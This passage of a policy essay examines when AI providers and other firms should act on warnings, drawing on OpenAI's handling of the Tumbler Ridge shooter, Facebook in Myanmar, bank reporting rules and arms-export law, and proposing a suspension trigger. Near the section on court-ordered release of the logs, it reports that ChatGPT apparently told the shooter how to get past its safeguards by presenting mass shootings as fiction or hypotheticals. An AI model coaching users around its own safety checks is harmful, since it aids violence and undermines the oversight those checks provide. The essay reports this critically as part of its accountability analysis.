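After police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account and continued to use ChatGPT. Its system for spotting banned users who return had missed her. The ban apparently did little to hinder her, and OpenAI lost track of someone its own staff had worried about. Families who sued in April allege that the ban was misleading because OpenAI gave users clear instructions for creating new accounts, according to CP24's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026).

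### A credible and imminent risk

OpenAI's rule in June 2025 was to contact police only when it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister in a letter that reviewers had not identified planning that met this standard, based on what they could see at the time.

"Credible" describes how likely the violence is, and "imminent" describes how soon it will come. The attack came about eight months after the ban. If a reviewer had known in June that Van Rootselaar would attack a school the following February, the risk would have been fully credible but arguably not imminent. A provider could easily make the same mistake with a government by waiting for imminent danger. A ministry building a surveillance system for next year's election poses no imminent danger, but this is when a restriction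 would achieve most.

The rule also required far more certainty than a comparison of harms would. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause. Suppose an unnecessary report does a thousandth as much harm as a mass shooting, and reporting someone who really is planning one prevents a tenth of that harm on average. By the cost-loss formula, the company should then report anyone with more than a 1% chance of carrying out an attack, a risk few people would call credible.

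Those figures are invented, and reporting could do much more harm in practice. Police visits to people in a mental-health crisis sometimes end in injury or death. If a chatbot could report them, users might stop confiding in it, including some it would have persuaded to get help. Police also couldn't investigate everyone who writes violent fiction. These are good reasons for a threshold well above 1%, but they don't explain why the danger has to be imminent.

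Nobody knows whether a report would have prevented the shooting. The Wall Street Journal reported that police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. Officers who had already taken those steps might not have done more after a report from OpenAI. But the police knew about the guns and OpenAI knew about the conversations, and each fact is more alarming when combined with the other. OpenAI's reviewers were judging the conversations without knowing what the police knew, which is an argument for reporting at a lower estimated probability of violence.

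### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote on 26 February, two days after OpenAI met Canadian ministers. She said the company now had mental-health and behavioural experts to help with difficult cases, and had made its criteria for calling the police more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, she said, OpenAI would report the account it had banned in June. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and periodic checks on its automated systems' thresholds.

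OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still says that the company notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". But reviewers can now infer a risk without a stated date, so "imminent" presumably excludes fewer people. OpenAI hasn't explained how soon the harm must be expected to count as imminent.

O'Leary's letter, written 16 days after the shooting, also suggests that some of the changes began before the attack, because she dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago". She didn't say when the new criteria took effect. If they took effect before 10 February, the June account already met OpenAI's standard for a report and nobody had gone back to check, though a dozen people remembered the conversations. Whenever a provider lowers a threshold, it should review recent cases that fell just short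 of the old one.

It is easy to write a rule that would have caught one known killer, but harder to tell how many other people OpenAI will report to the police under the new rule, and how many of them are dangerous. OpenAI would have to publish how many accounts its reviewers considered under each version of the rule, how many they reported and what the police found. Its April description of the process includes none of this.

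### Who made the decision

The Wall Street Journal attributed the decision to OpenAI's "leaders" without naming them, and the lawsuits now depend partly on who they were. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed on 2 September by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the public relations and policy department overruled them. They say that either the department's head, Chris Lehane, or someone in his chain of command made the decision, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified it.

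OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said that Lehane had no part in the original decision and that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself. He also denied that public relations or politics played any role. The complaint makes its allegation "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiffs think it is true but don't claim to know it first-hand. Without emails or testimony, outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right.

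The two versions imply different remedies. If Kwon is right, trained people applied a rule that was too strict, and a better rule would probably have led to a report. If the plaintiffs are right, the investigators had already concluded that the threat was credible, and an executive with other priorities could have overruled them under almost any rule. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at safety systems are those who make money from them, a broader complaint that would hold under either version.

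### The lawsuits and investigations

In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police, in a letter published in a local newspaper (Fortune, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town*, 2026). The families of seven people killed or injured in the shooting sued the same month. Another 30 lawsuits followed in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed them on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

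OpenAI has asked the court in California to dismiss the cases. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes its argument that the shooting raises questions about British Columbia's police, schools, gun laws and mental-health care, which courts there are best placed to judge. This argument is about where to hold the trial and doesn't settle whether OpenAI was negligent. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reported on 22 September that the province had also sued the company. In an earlier statement, the B.C. government (2026) had accused OpenAI of a "documented failure" to tell police about explicit threats.

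Official findings may take a while. Police are still investigating. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating too, but OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review an order to hand over certain documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

The conversations themselves should become public sooner, because on 3 December the judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep them all sealed. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages about making weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) also summarises reporting by the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar instructions for getting around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as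 fictional or hypothetical. If that is accurate, the instructions were for producing exactly the kind of text that human reviewers find hardest to judge.

Readers of the logs will be able to judge for themselves how alarming the conversations were, but unlike OpenAI's reviewers, they will know what happened next. A fairer test would be to mix her conversations with those of 50 other users whom OpenAI banned for violent content, remove the names, and ask experienced threat assessors which ones they would report.

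### Facebook in Myanmar

Facebook had a much longer series of warnings. From 2013, researchers and activists told the company that people in Myanmar were using its platform to spread hatred of Muslims, particularly the Rohingya minority. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Soldiers posing as fans of pop stars and other celebrities had secretly run some of the Facebook pages that spread the hatred. Facebook removed the army's commander-in-chief and other senior officers from its platform a year after the campaign began, on the day that United Nations investigators called for generals to be prosecuted for genocide.

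The consultancy BSR assessed Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar at Facebook's request and published its report in November 2018. Facebook agreed that it hadn't done enough to keep people from using the platform "to foment division and incite offline violence". Facebook had been badly equipped to detect the problem. In early 2015 only two of its reviewers could speak Burmese, and many people in Myanmar typed in a font encoding that its software handled poorly.

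Outsiders had told Facebook about content its own reviewers couldn't read, so poor visibility explains only part of the delay. The company could have hired Burmese speakers after the first warning, even if it doubted the warning. BSR's report focused on risks and recommendations, not on who inside Facebook had received each message, so it doesn't establish whether executives misjudged the danger or gave it too little priority.

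### Where each company went wrong

| | Seeing | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The main failure: it didn't know what the unit stored | Unpublished, but evidence short of proof was enough | Fairly quick once the allegation was specific |
| OpenAI | Caught the first account and missed the second | Probably too strict, because it required imminent danger | Disputed |
| Facebook | Poor, with very few Burmese-speaking reviewers | Unclear | Years late, despite repeated warnings from outsiders |

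A lower threshold would have done little for Microsoft in May 2025, because its reviewers reported no evidence to compare with it. Better detection wouldn't have changed OpenAI's decision in June, because a dozen employees had already read the conversations. Facebook needed both better detection and someone with the authority to fund it. A provider that copies the remedy from the wrong case could easily spend a year improving a part of its system that already works.

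The cases also differ in what each company stood to lose by acting. Microsoft risked losing a prominent customer, though its own employees had protested for months before the Guardian's story. OpenAI had nothing obvious to lose by calling the police about a user it had already banned, and it still didn't call. Money therefore can't be the whole explanation for inaction. The plaintiffs think OpenAI feared bad publicity.

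We can learn very little from three failures about how companies usually treat warnings, because failures are the cases that become public. Outsiders don't know how many equally serious warnings the companies handled well. Much of what outsiders know about these three failures also comes from the companies themselves or from people suing them.

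## What do the rules for banks, exporters and military aid show?

Microsoft, OpenAI and Facebook had few fixed rules to follow when they received warnings. Banks, exporters and governments that supply weapons have worked under such rules for years, and their experience suggests how a trigger might go wrong.

| Rule | Evidence needed | Who must act | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank reporting | The bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" wrongdoing | The bank | A confidential report to the Treasury, normally within 30 days |
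| US export controls | Knowledge, including awareness of a "high probability" | The exporter | No shipment without a licence |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6 | Knowledge that the arms would be used for atrocities | The exporting government | Refusal |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | An "overriding risk" of serious violations | The exporting government | Refusal |
| US Leahy laws | "Credible information" of a gross violation | The State and Defense Departments | No aid to the unit responsible |
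| UN Guiding Principles | No fixed level of proof | Any company | Pressure on the client, then possibly an end to the relationship |

A bank's suspicion, the weakest evidence in the table, leads only to a report. That fits the cost-loss formula, because a report harms an innocent customer much less than a refusal does.

### Why banks report suspicions

Criminals can get around a precise rule once they know it. US banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000, so money launderers split large deposits into smaller ones. In 1996 the government added the suspicious activity report, which relies on the bank's judgment. Officials left "suspicious" vague so that launderers couldn't be sure what banks would report. An AI provider would have the same problem with precise rules if it published its exact indicators. If a ministry knew that a request to remove a warrant check would trigger a review,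 it could write that part of the code itself.

The current US rule, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), covers transactions of $5,000 or more. A bank must report one if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. It must also report a transaction that is out of character for the customer or has no apparent lawful purpose, if it has examined the facts and found no reasonable explanation.

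The 30 days start when the bank first detects the facts, so managers can't delay the deadline by taking longer to be convinced. A bank that hasn't identified a suspect gets another 30 days. If the crime is still going on, the bank must also telephone the police immediately.

The law bars the bank from telling the customer about the report and protects the bank from lawsuits for filing it. An AI provider also needs secrecy, since a ministry that learns of an investigation can move its data. But the provider can't simply copy the bank, which reports to a government that can investigate, because the ministry is itself part of a government. The provider could report to its own government instead, but that government may be the ministry's ally.

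### How many reports anyone uses

Financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, or about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million in 2022. These figures come from the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports.

Banks say that investigators follow up on very few reports of suspicious activity. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 of its members for *Getting to Effectiveness*. In 2017, those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to further questions from law enforcement. The institute wants lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the share they use is probably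 higher.

FinCEN's figures make the filings look more useful. In 2025, 88.6% of the cases opened by the tax service's criminal investigators had at least one filing about the main subject. Such filings were linked to 38.8% of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime and 15.1% of those into international terrorism. But these figures include routine cash reports, which many honest restaurants and shops generate, so a link doesn't mean the report helped.

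Both sets of figures can be right, because the banks counted how many reports proved useful, which is close to precision, while FinCEN counted how many investigations had a report on file. Only 11.7% of the tax service's investigations began with a report. More often, it seems, investigators already have a suspect and search the database for more information.

A provider could use weak indicators in the same way. Microsoft's large storage bill meant little until the Guardian's sources explained it. A provider could log odd requests and sudden growth in storage without investigating every entry, and reviewers could search the log when a stronger accusation arrives. The log would be sensitive, so the provider would have to limit who can search it and how long it keeps the entries.

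US law also lets banks share suspicions with each other. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so, and they cited this sharing in over 65,000 reports in 2025. AI companies already exchange some tips, as OpenAI did with Anthropic about the network in Kenya. But a standing arrangement would make it harder for a banned client to start again with a competitor.

### When heavier fines produce worse information

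A government that wants banks to report more crime can raise the fine for failing to report it. The economist Előd Takáts showed how this can backfire in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006; final version 2011).

In his model, a bank handles a transfer that may be money laundering. It can pay to check the transfer, which gives it an imperfect signal, and then decide whether to report. Investigators see only whether the bank filed a report, and they decide how hard to look. They fine the bank if they prove laundering that it didn't report, but they never fine it for reporting an innocent customer.

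Suppose the check suggests that the transfer is innocent. The bank will still report it if the expected fine for staying silent is larger than the cost of a report:

$$\beta_0 \times I_0 \times F > c$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the chance that a transfer is laundering although it looks innocent, $I_0$ is the chance that investigators uncover laundering nobody reported, $F$ is the fine and $c$ is the cost of filing.

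An example with invented figures illustrates what happens as the fine rises. Suppose 1% of transfers are laundering and the bank's check is right 90% of the time. A transfer that looks suspicious after the check then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and one that looks innocent has a 0.11% chance. A check costs $90, a report costs $100, and investigators uncover 10% of unreported laundering.

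| Fine | What the bank does | Chance that a reported transfer is laundering |
|---|---|---|
| Below about $112,000 | Skips the checks and risks the fine | No reports |
| About $112,000 to $892,000 | Checks every transfer and reports the suspicious ones | 8.3% |
| Above about $892,000 | Reports every transfer | 1% |

With the highest fines, reports no longer help investigators tell one transfer from another, since the investigators would have guessed 1% without a report. In the model they are perfectly attentive, so the cause isn't fatigue from too many false alarms.

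Takáts concludes that fines for not reporting should fall as the crime gets more harmful, because investigators look harder for a more harmful crime and are already more likely to catch a bank that stays silent. He also suggests charging banks a fee for each report, which could be returned to the industry as a whole, and promising a period without fines to banks with a good reporting record.

His US evidence fits the model but is limited. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks' annual filings grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained that banks were filing defensively, whether or not they suspected anything. However, this evidence covers one country over a few years, and prosecutors may have had other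 priorities after the attacks of September 2001.

Evidence from Italy is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspected banks filed more reports. The increase wasn't confined to low-quality reports, perhaps because inspectors can examine how a bank reaches its decisions. But in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, another Italian study, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) warn that more accurate reporting can weaken deterrence.

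A provider could easily recreate the problem among its own staff. If reviewers lose their jobs for missing an abusive ministry but never hear about the harmless ones they flag, they will flag every ministry. Unlike the bank in Takáts's model, though, a reviewer can state a probability, which would preserve some information if her probabilities are well calibrated.

US regulators are now trying to cut useless reports. In October 2025 FinCEN (2025) and the banking agencies clarified that cash transactions near the $10,000 limit don't require a suspicious activity report without some sign of evasion. They also clarified that banks don't have to separately review a customer after each report. In 2000 FinCEN had only suggested that banks report continuing activity every 90 days, but over time people came to treat this as requiring such reviews.

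In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed rebuilding banks' programmes around effectiveness. *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, under which its supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures. The October guidance confirmed that banks needn't record why they decided not to file a report. That makes sense for a bank with a million alerts, but a provider with a few hundred government clients should record its reasons so that it can review dismissed alerts later.

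The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, cites an estimate that doubling the dollar thresholds for reporting would have cut suspicious activity reports by only 21% in 2018, compared with 65% for cash reports.

### De-risking

A bank that fears fines can also drop the customers who might cause them, a practice called de-risking. This can affect a whole country when large international banks stop serving its local banks. Local banks in poorer countries depend on these "correspondent" banks to make payments abroad, exchange currencies and finance trade. Correspondent banks withdrew from emerging Europe after the cost of complying with financial-crime rules rose, according to *How the Withdrawal of Global Correspondent Banks Hurts Emerging Europe* by Borchert, de Haas and colleagues.

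Using export records, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues also found in *Broken Relationships* that when a local bank lost its correspondent bank, its business customers exported much less. Small and medium-sized firms suffered most. Some firms made up part of the loss by selling more at home, but their total revenue and employment still fell, and others closed. The drop was large enough to show in the national exports of the countries most affected.

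None of these firms had to be suspected of anything. The correspondent bank weighed its modest profit from a small country against the possible fine and did not consider the exporters' losses. An AI provider facing heavy penalties for abuse in Chad, for example, might likewise stop serving the country, which would meet its obligations but cut off every clinic and newspaper there. A trigger is less likely to have this effect if it requires the provider to review individual accounts and to justify separately any decision to stop serving a whole country.

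### Exporters who avoid finding out

Under US export rules, a company can be liable for something it deliberately avoided learning. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security defines knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is true. It infers this awareness if a seller consciously disregards the facts or wilfully avoids them.

The bureau also publishes a list of "red flags", such as a customer who is reluctant to say what the product is for, offers cash for a very expensive item, or turns down routine installation and training. Another is a product that doesn't suit the buyer's business, as when a small bakery orders several sophisticated lasers. If there are no red flags, the exporter can generally take the customer's word. If there is one, the exporter must ask about the product's use and destination. If the answers don't resolve the concern,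 the exporter should drop the sale or send the facts to the bureau and wait.

Providers could copy this middle step, in which the seller must ask a question when it sees a warning sign. A request to remove a warrant check would be a good sign to use. The ministry might explain that it is testing the software with invented data, and the provider could then ask to see the test.

Under the guidance, exporters should not "self-blind", for example by having sales staff discourage customers from discussing how they will use a product. Self-blinding is harder to identify at a cloud company. Microsoft had good reasons to promise not to read customers' files, but a sales team would have no such excuse for advising a ministry to leave a project's purpose off the order form.

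Nobody knows how many dangerous sales the red flags have prevented, because sellers rarely announce that they have turned down an order, but failures are easier to find. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. According to the US Justice Department, the university bought under another name, and Cadence's head of sales in China had told colleagues to write its real name only in Chinese characters. Some of the employees who worked most closely with the customer knew who it was and hid this from the company's export-control staff.

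The bureau applied the same approach to AI in May 2025. It warned that companies may need a licence to provide computing power for training a model if they know the model will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in countries such as China. The warning didn't cover police who use a finished model to track their country's citizens.

### Arms sales and "overriding risk"

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, applies one test when misuse of exported arms is nearly certain and another when it is only a risk. Article 6 forbids a government to authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Otherwise, Article 7 requires the government to assess whether the arms could be used for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. It must consider ways to reduce that risk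 and refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains.

The treaty doesn't define "overriding". Switzerland and Liechtenstein declared that they would refuse an export if the harm was more likely than not, even after precautions. New Zealand reads it as "substantial", which could mean a risk well below 50%. By the cost-loss formula, 50% is a very high threshold for refusing a weapons sale, since a massacre does far more harm than a lost sale. A provider that writes "serious risk" into its trigger without a number should expect its reviewers to disagree as widely.

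Article 7 is also weak on what happens after a sale is approved. If new information comes to light, the article only encourages the exporting government to reassess. Anthropic's published criteria for government customers have a similar gap.

A government can find that its threshold has been met and still exempt the most important items. In September 2024 the United Kingdom, applying its own licensing criteria, found a clear risk that Israel might use some British equipment in serious violations of humanitarian law. It suspended about 30 of 350 licences but largely exempted parts for the F-35 fighter, because withholding them would have disrupted supplies to allied air forces that also fly it. The High Court rejected a legal challenge in June 2025 and left the decision to ministers and Parliament. A provider could face a similar problem if one contract covered both a security ministry and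 the country's hospitals, so it would do well to give them separate contracts from the start.

### The Leahy laws and an awkward ally

Of these rules, the US Leahy laws come closest to a trigger for cutting off a state client. One covers State Department aid and the other covers Defense Department aid. The State Department version forbids aid to a unit of a foreign security force if the secretary of state has "credible information" that the unit committed a gross violation of human rights, which in practice means torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance or rape.

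Credible information can fall well short of proof in court. Once the secretary has it, aid must stop, though it can resume if the government takes effective steps to bring those responsible to justice. The Defense Department's law also has exceptions for disaster relief and national security emergencies, and a waiver for extraordinary circumstances.

Because the laws apply to units, the United States can refuse one battalion and still train the rest of an army. Microsoft similarly cut off services to Unit 8200 but not to the rest of Israel's military. This approach works less well for ammunition and other supplies that an army distributes itself. The United States is supposed to give the foreign government a list of units that may not receive those supplies, and relies on that government to comply.

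In the early 2010s, human rights violations led the State Department to reject only roughly 1% of the units and individuals it vetted. It held up more for lack of information. The low rejection rate could mean that most units hadn't committed violations, that embassies didn't propose units they expected to fail, or that officials didn't look very hard.

Critics say that the department protects important allies, particularly Israel. Charles Blaha, who used to run the office that does the vetting, said in 2024 that a special process for Israel had never found a unit ineligible. That process involves more senior officials and consultation with the Israeli government, while ordinary staff can stop aid to most countries on their own judgment. The same year, the department concluded that five Israeli units had committed gross violations before the war in Gaza, but it kept all five eligible because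 it judged that Israel had dealt with the cases. The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that a classified review by a government watchdog had found many hundreds of potential violations by Israeli units in Gaza, which would take the department years to examine.

The State Department argues that Israel has independent courts capable of punishing offenders, which the law allows it to consider. But the law requires a cutoff only after officials find the evidence credible, so officials who don't want to cut off a unit can keep asking for more information and never formally make that finding. An AI provider would have the same weakness if ordinary reviewers could suspend a small police force but only the chief executive could make the finding needed to suspend its largest customer.

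The Leahy laws also apply only after a unit has tortured or killed somebody, so they can't stop a first offence. A provider that adopted only this test would have had no reason to act while the consultant in Mali was still writing the code.

### Pressure first, then departure

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are the only standard in the table that applies to every company. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They aren't legally binding, but under them a company should look for harm it might cause, contribute to or be linked to through its clients. In a conflict area, UN experts expect "heightened" due diligence, which includes studying the conflict and how the company's products might affect it.

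A company that finds a problem should first use its leverage, meaning its ability to change what the client does. If it has too little, it should try to get more, for instance by acting with other suppliers. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing how leaving might harm people's rights. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see a change. A company that stays should be able to show what it is doing about the abuse.

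This order suits a client that might respond to pressure, such as a ministry that would restore a warrant check to keep its access. It is riskier with a secret police force, which could use a month of talks to finish its system. In either case, a provider should set its conditions before the client builds anything.

Companies reach very different conclusions from the same Guiding Principles. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, compares three companies. It credits Microsoft with investigating and restricting its client, and Anthropic with keeping its two limits despite serious consequences for the company, although the military had already used Claude in lethal operations. It condemns Palantir, which formed a strategic partnership with Israel in January 2024 and has defended that work, but the Guiding Principles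 give nobody the power to penalise Palantir.

The institute also reports that some of Microsoft's engineers in Israel were veterans of Unit 8200 and worked directly with the unit to adapt Azure to its needs. Some apparently knew that the data included raw intelligence. According to IHRB, Microsoft's first review cleared the company partly because the employees who knew the most disclosed the least. Due diligence that relies on interviews with the staff who manage the client's account can therefore miss the abuse it is meant to find. The head of the Israeli subsidiary has since left, and Microsoft has placed the subsidiary under its French management.

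The Guiding Principles also give companies an answer to governments that demand "all lawful use" of their models. Allison-Hope and Levine (2026), in *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’*, argue that national law can permit what international human rights law forbids, and that some governments openly disregard their own laws. A company that accepts this demand from the US government will also find it harder to refuse a more repressive government. Under the Guiding Principles, when local law conflicts with human rights, a company should respect those rights as far as it can.

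Draft US rules for civilian AI purchases, first reported in March 2026, would give the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system for any lawful purpose, according to Allison-Hope and Levine. A provider that agreed to such a term might have to breach its contract to act on its own trigger.

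## How could a trigger be written so that people act on it?

When an employee of a US bank suspects a customer, the bank must file a report, normally within 30 days. None of the published rules from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft gives staff an equally clear instruction about a government client. Monnier and colleagues want clear thresholds for action and a procedure shared by agencies, to improve the response to conflict forecasts. An AI provider's trigger would need several other parts as well.

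### The parts of a trigger

| Part | What the provider writes down | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Named indicators | The events and requests that count, such as a coup or a request to drop a warrant check | Staff see a warning sign and don't know that it matters |
| Threshold | A probability for each restriction | Readers of "overriding risk" each supply their own number |
| Standard of proof | What the estimate must rest on, and who has to have checked it | Reviewers count one source twice, or executives keep asking for more evidence |
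| Default action | The restriction that follows unless somebody stops it | A correct warning arrives and nobody knows what to do with it |
| Deadline | Hours or days, counted from the first evidence | The client moves its data while the provider deliberates |
| Named decider | One job title, and a deputy | A dozen people discuss the case, and later nobody agrees who decided |
| Override with written reasons | Who can stop the default action, and what they must sign | An executive lets the matter drop and leaves no record |
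| Review outside sales | Reviewers whose pay doesn't depend on the account | The people closest to the client protect it |
| Appeal | Where the client can object, and how soon it gets an answer | A harmless customer stays cut off |
| Conditions for restoring access | The facts that would end the restriction | A short suspension becomes permanent, or lapses once attention moves on |

The threshold and the standard of proof are easy to confuse. The threshold is how probable the abuse must be, and the standard of proof is the kind of evidence that must support that estimate, such as at least one document that a reviewer has read. A rumour might persuade someone that abuse is 60% likely and still fail the standard of proof.

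The default action and the override probably change behaviour the most. If the rule reads "may suspend", an employee who wants to suspend a ministry has to persuade an executive. If suspension is the default, an executive who wants to keep the ministry as a client has to override it with a signed, written reason, so a decision not to suspend is as visible as a suspension.

Here is how the central rule might read:

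> If two reviewers who don't work in sales each put the probability that a state customer is tracking people for their politics at 50% or more, and they have checked at least one piece of the evidence themselves, the head of safety suspends the account within 72 hours. Only the chief executive can stop the suspension, by sending signed reasons to the outside panel before the 72 hours end. The customer can appeal to the panel, which answers within 14 days. Access returns when the panel finds that the tracking has stopped and that somebody independent can verify this.

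The indicators would go in a confidential annex, out of the ministry's sight.

### One ministry, from contract to cut-off

In this invented case, a security ministry buys a service that reads scanned documents, translates and summarises them, and links names that appear in more than one document. The provider reviews the account at a 2% probability of abuse, switches off functions at 20%, suspends the account at 50% and terminates it at 90%. The suspension threshold is higher than the 40% calculated earlier because switching off functions prevents some of the harm.

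Forecasters give the country a 5% chance of a new mass killing within two years. The provider treats this as a reason to ask more questions before signing, not as the probability that the ministry will misuse the service. To estimate that probability, the provider starts from its own records, in which one in 25 comparable clients turned out to be abusive.

| Month | New evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of abuse | Action |
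|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | None yet | – | 4% | Review before signing |
| March | Thousands of pages of names and addresses | 10 | 29% | Switch off name-linking |
| Six days later | An explanation that checks out | Cancels the 10 | 4% | Switch it back on |
| September | Emergency rule | 3 | 11% | New review, no restriction |
| October | Request to drop the court-order field | 5 | 38% | Switch off name-linking and bulk uploads |
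| November | Membership lists of an opposition party | 8 | 83% | Suspend |
| December | Arrests that match the uploads | 10 | 98% | Terminate |

The January review adds two terms to the contract. Every batch of documents about named people must carry a court-order number or a stated administrative purpose, and reviewers may read a sample of the documents whenever the probability of abuse exceeds 20%.

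The March alarm is false. Long lists of addresses are ten times as common among abusive ministries as among harmless ones, so the provider switches off name-linking and asks the ministry why it needs the lists. The ministry answers that an earthquake has hit one province and it is paying compensation. Reviewers read a sample, find a damage assessment beside each name, and check the villages against public satellite images. After an earthquake, such lists are as common among harmless ministries as among abusive ones, so the probability of abuse returns to 4%. Some families get their money a week late. The provider records the mistake and lowers the ratio for address lists that arrive just after a disaster.

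In September the president issues a decree that postpones an election and lets the ministry detain people without charge. The provider has to review the account within a week, but it leaves every function on, because the decree is evidence about the government and not about what the ministry does with its documents.

In October the ministry asks the provider to remove the field for court-order numbers. Reviewers would normally give this request a ratio of 20, but they use 5 because the decree has suspended court orders, which gives even a harmless ministry a reason to ask. The ministry can still translate single documents while the reviewers read a new sample.

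The sample contains the membership lists of an opposition party and a journalists' union, with an instruction to find everyone who is on both. One reviewer puts the probability of abuse at 75% and the other at 90%. They don't need to settle the difference, since both figures are above 50%. The sales director asks for a delay until the contract comes up for renewal in January, but isn't the person who decides. The head of safety suspends the account on the second day, and the chief executive doesn't intervene.

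The ministry appeals and produces an order from a new emergency court. A court order would normally cut the odds of abuse tenfold, but this court has approved every request, so an abusive ministry could get an order as easily as a harmless one. The panel rejects the appeal. A human rights group then names 60 people whom police arrested in November. Reviewers find 41 of them on lists the ministry had uploaded a few days before their arrest. The group had no access to the uploads, so its list is independent evidence. The provider ends the contract and refuses new accounts to the ministry and its contractors, while everyone else in the country keeps access.

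During the suspension, the ministry could have regained access by restoring the court-order field and accepting an inspector whom both sides trusted. After termination, it has to wait a year before reapplying, and the panel will also ask what happened to the people the ministry arrested.

The trigger worked here largely because the provider could read the documents. If the ministry had bought a service without data retention, the evidence would have stopped at 38% in October and the account would still be open. The October restriction gave the ministry about three weeks' notice that somebody was suspicious. Reading the sample in three days would have helped the 41 people more than any change to the thresholds.

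### Rules and judgement

The provider wrote its rule before anyone knew which contract it would end, which is the main argument for fixed rules. In November the head of safety didn't have to win a debate with the sales director about this customer, and the provider would have had to treat its largest client the same way.

Rules have well-known weaknesses. The ministry could have evaded this one by sending 50 pages at a time, if it had learned that bulk uploads attract attention. Rules also become outdated, so a list of suspicious chat requests may miss an AI agent that follows a target for weeks after a single harmless-looking instruction. Rules also cause false alarms, as this one did after the earthquake.

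Relying only on judgement avoids these problems but brings back delay and pressure. It is better to use judgement to assess the evidence and fixed rules to govern the response. In the ministry's case, people made every estimate, and someone had to look at the address lists to see that they were a relief register. But the deadline, the decision-maker and the consequence were set before the case began.

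Gaming the indicators is harder if the provider also picks a few government accounts at random each month for a full review. These reviews would show how much abuse the indicators miss. The list of indicators could expire after a year unless someone renews it, so that it can't become outdated without anyone noticing.

Reviewers can still undermine a rule that depends on their judgement. One who wants to avoid a fight over suspension may write 45% when they believe the figure is 55%. The two reviewers should therefore record their estimates before they talk to each other. The provider, or preferably the outside panel, should also check how the estimates are distributed. If many fall between 45% and 49% and hardly any between 50% and 54%, reviewers are probably lowering their estimates to stay below 50%.

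### Money that moves on a flood forecast

Humanitarian agencies have already used forecasts to trigger the automatic release of money, an approach the United Nations tried in 2020 for monsoon floods in Bangladesh. According to the Center for Global Development, the planners had prepared money from the UN's emergency fund, a register of vulnerable households, a detailed plan, and decision rules that used flood models.

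The dates come from the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*. The UN's emergency relief coordinator approved the plan on 26 June. On 4 July the forecast reached a "readiness" trigger, set ten days ahead of a flood, which automatically released the money to the agencies. On 11 July it reached the full trigger, and within five days the World Food Programme (WFP) had sent cash to almost 23,000 households. Each household got 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks' food. A similar response in 2019 took about three months longer.

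*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* compared these households with similar ones that missed the payment because the flood came quickly and Covid-19 restricted movement. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. CSAE, a research centre at Oxford, later gave the study's figure as 52%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

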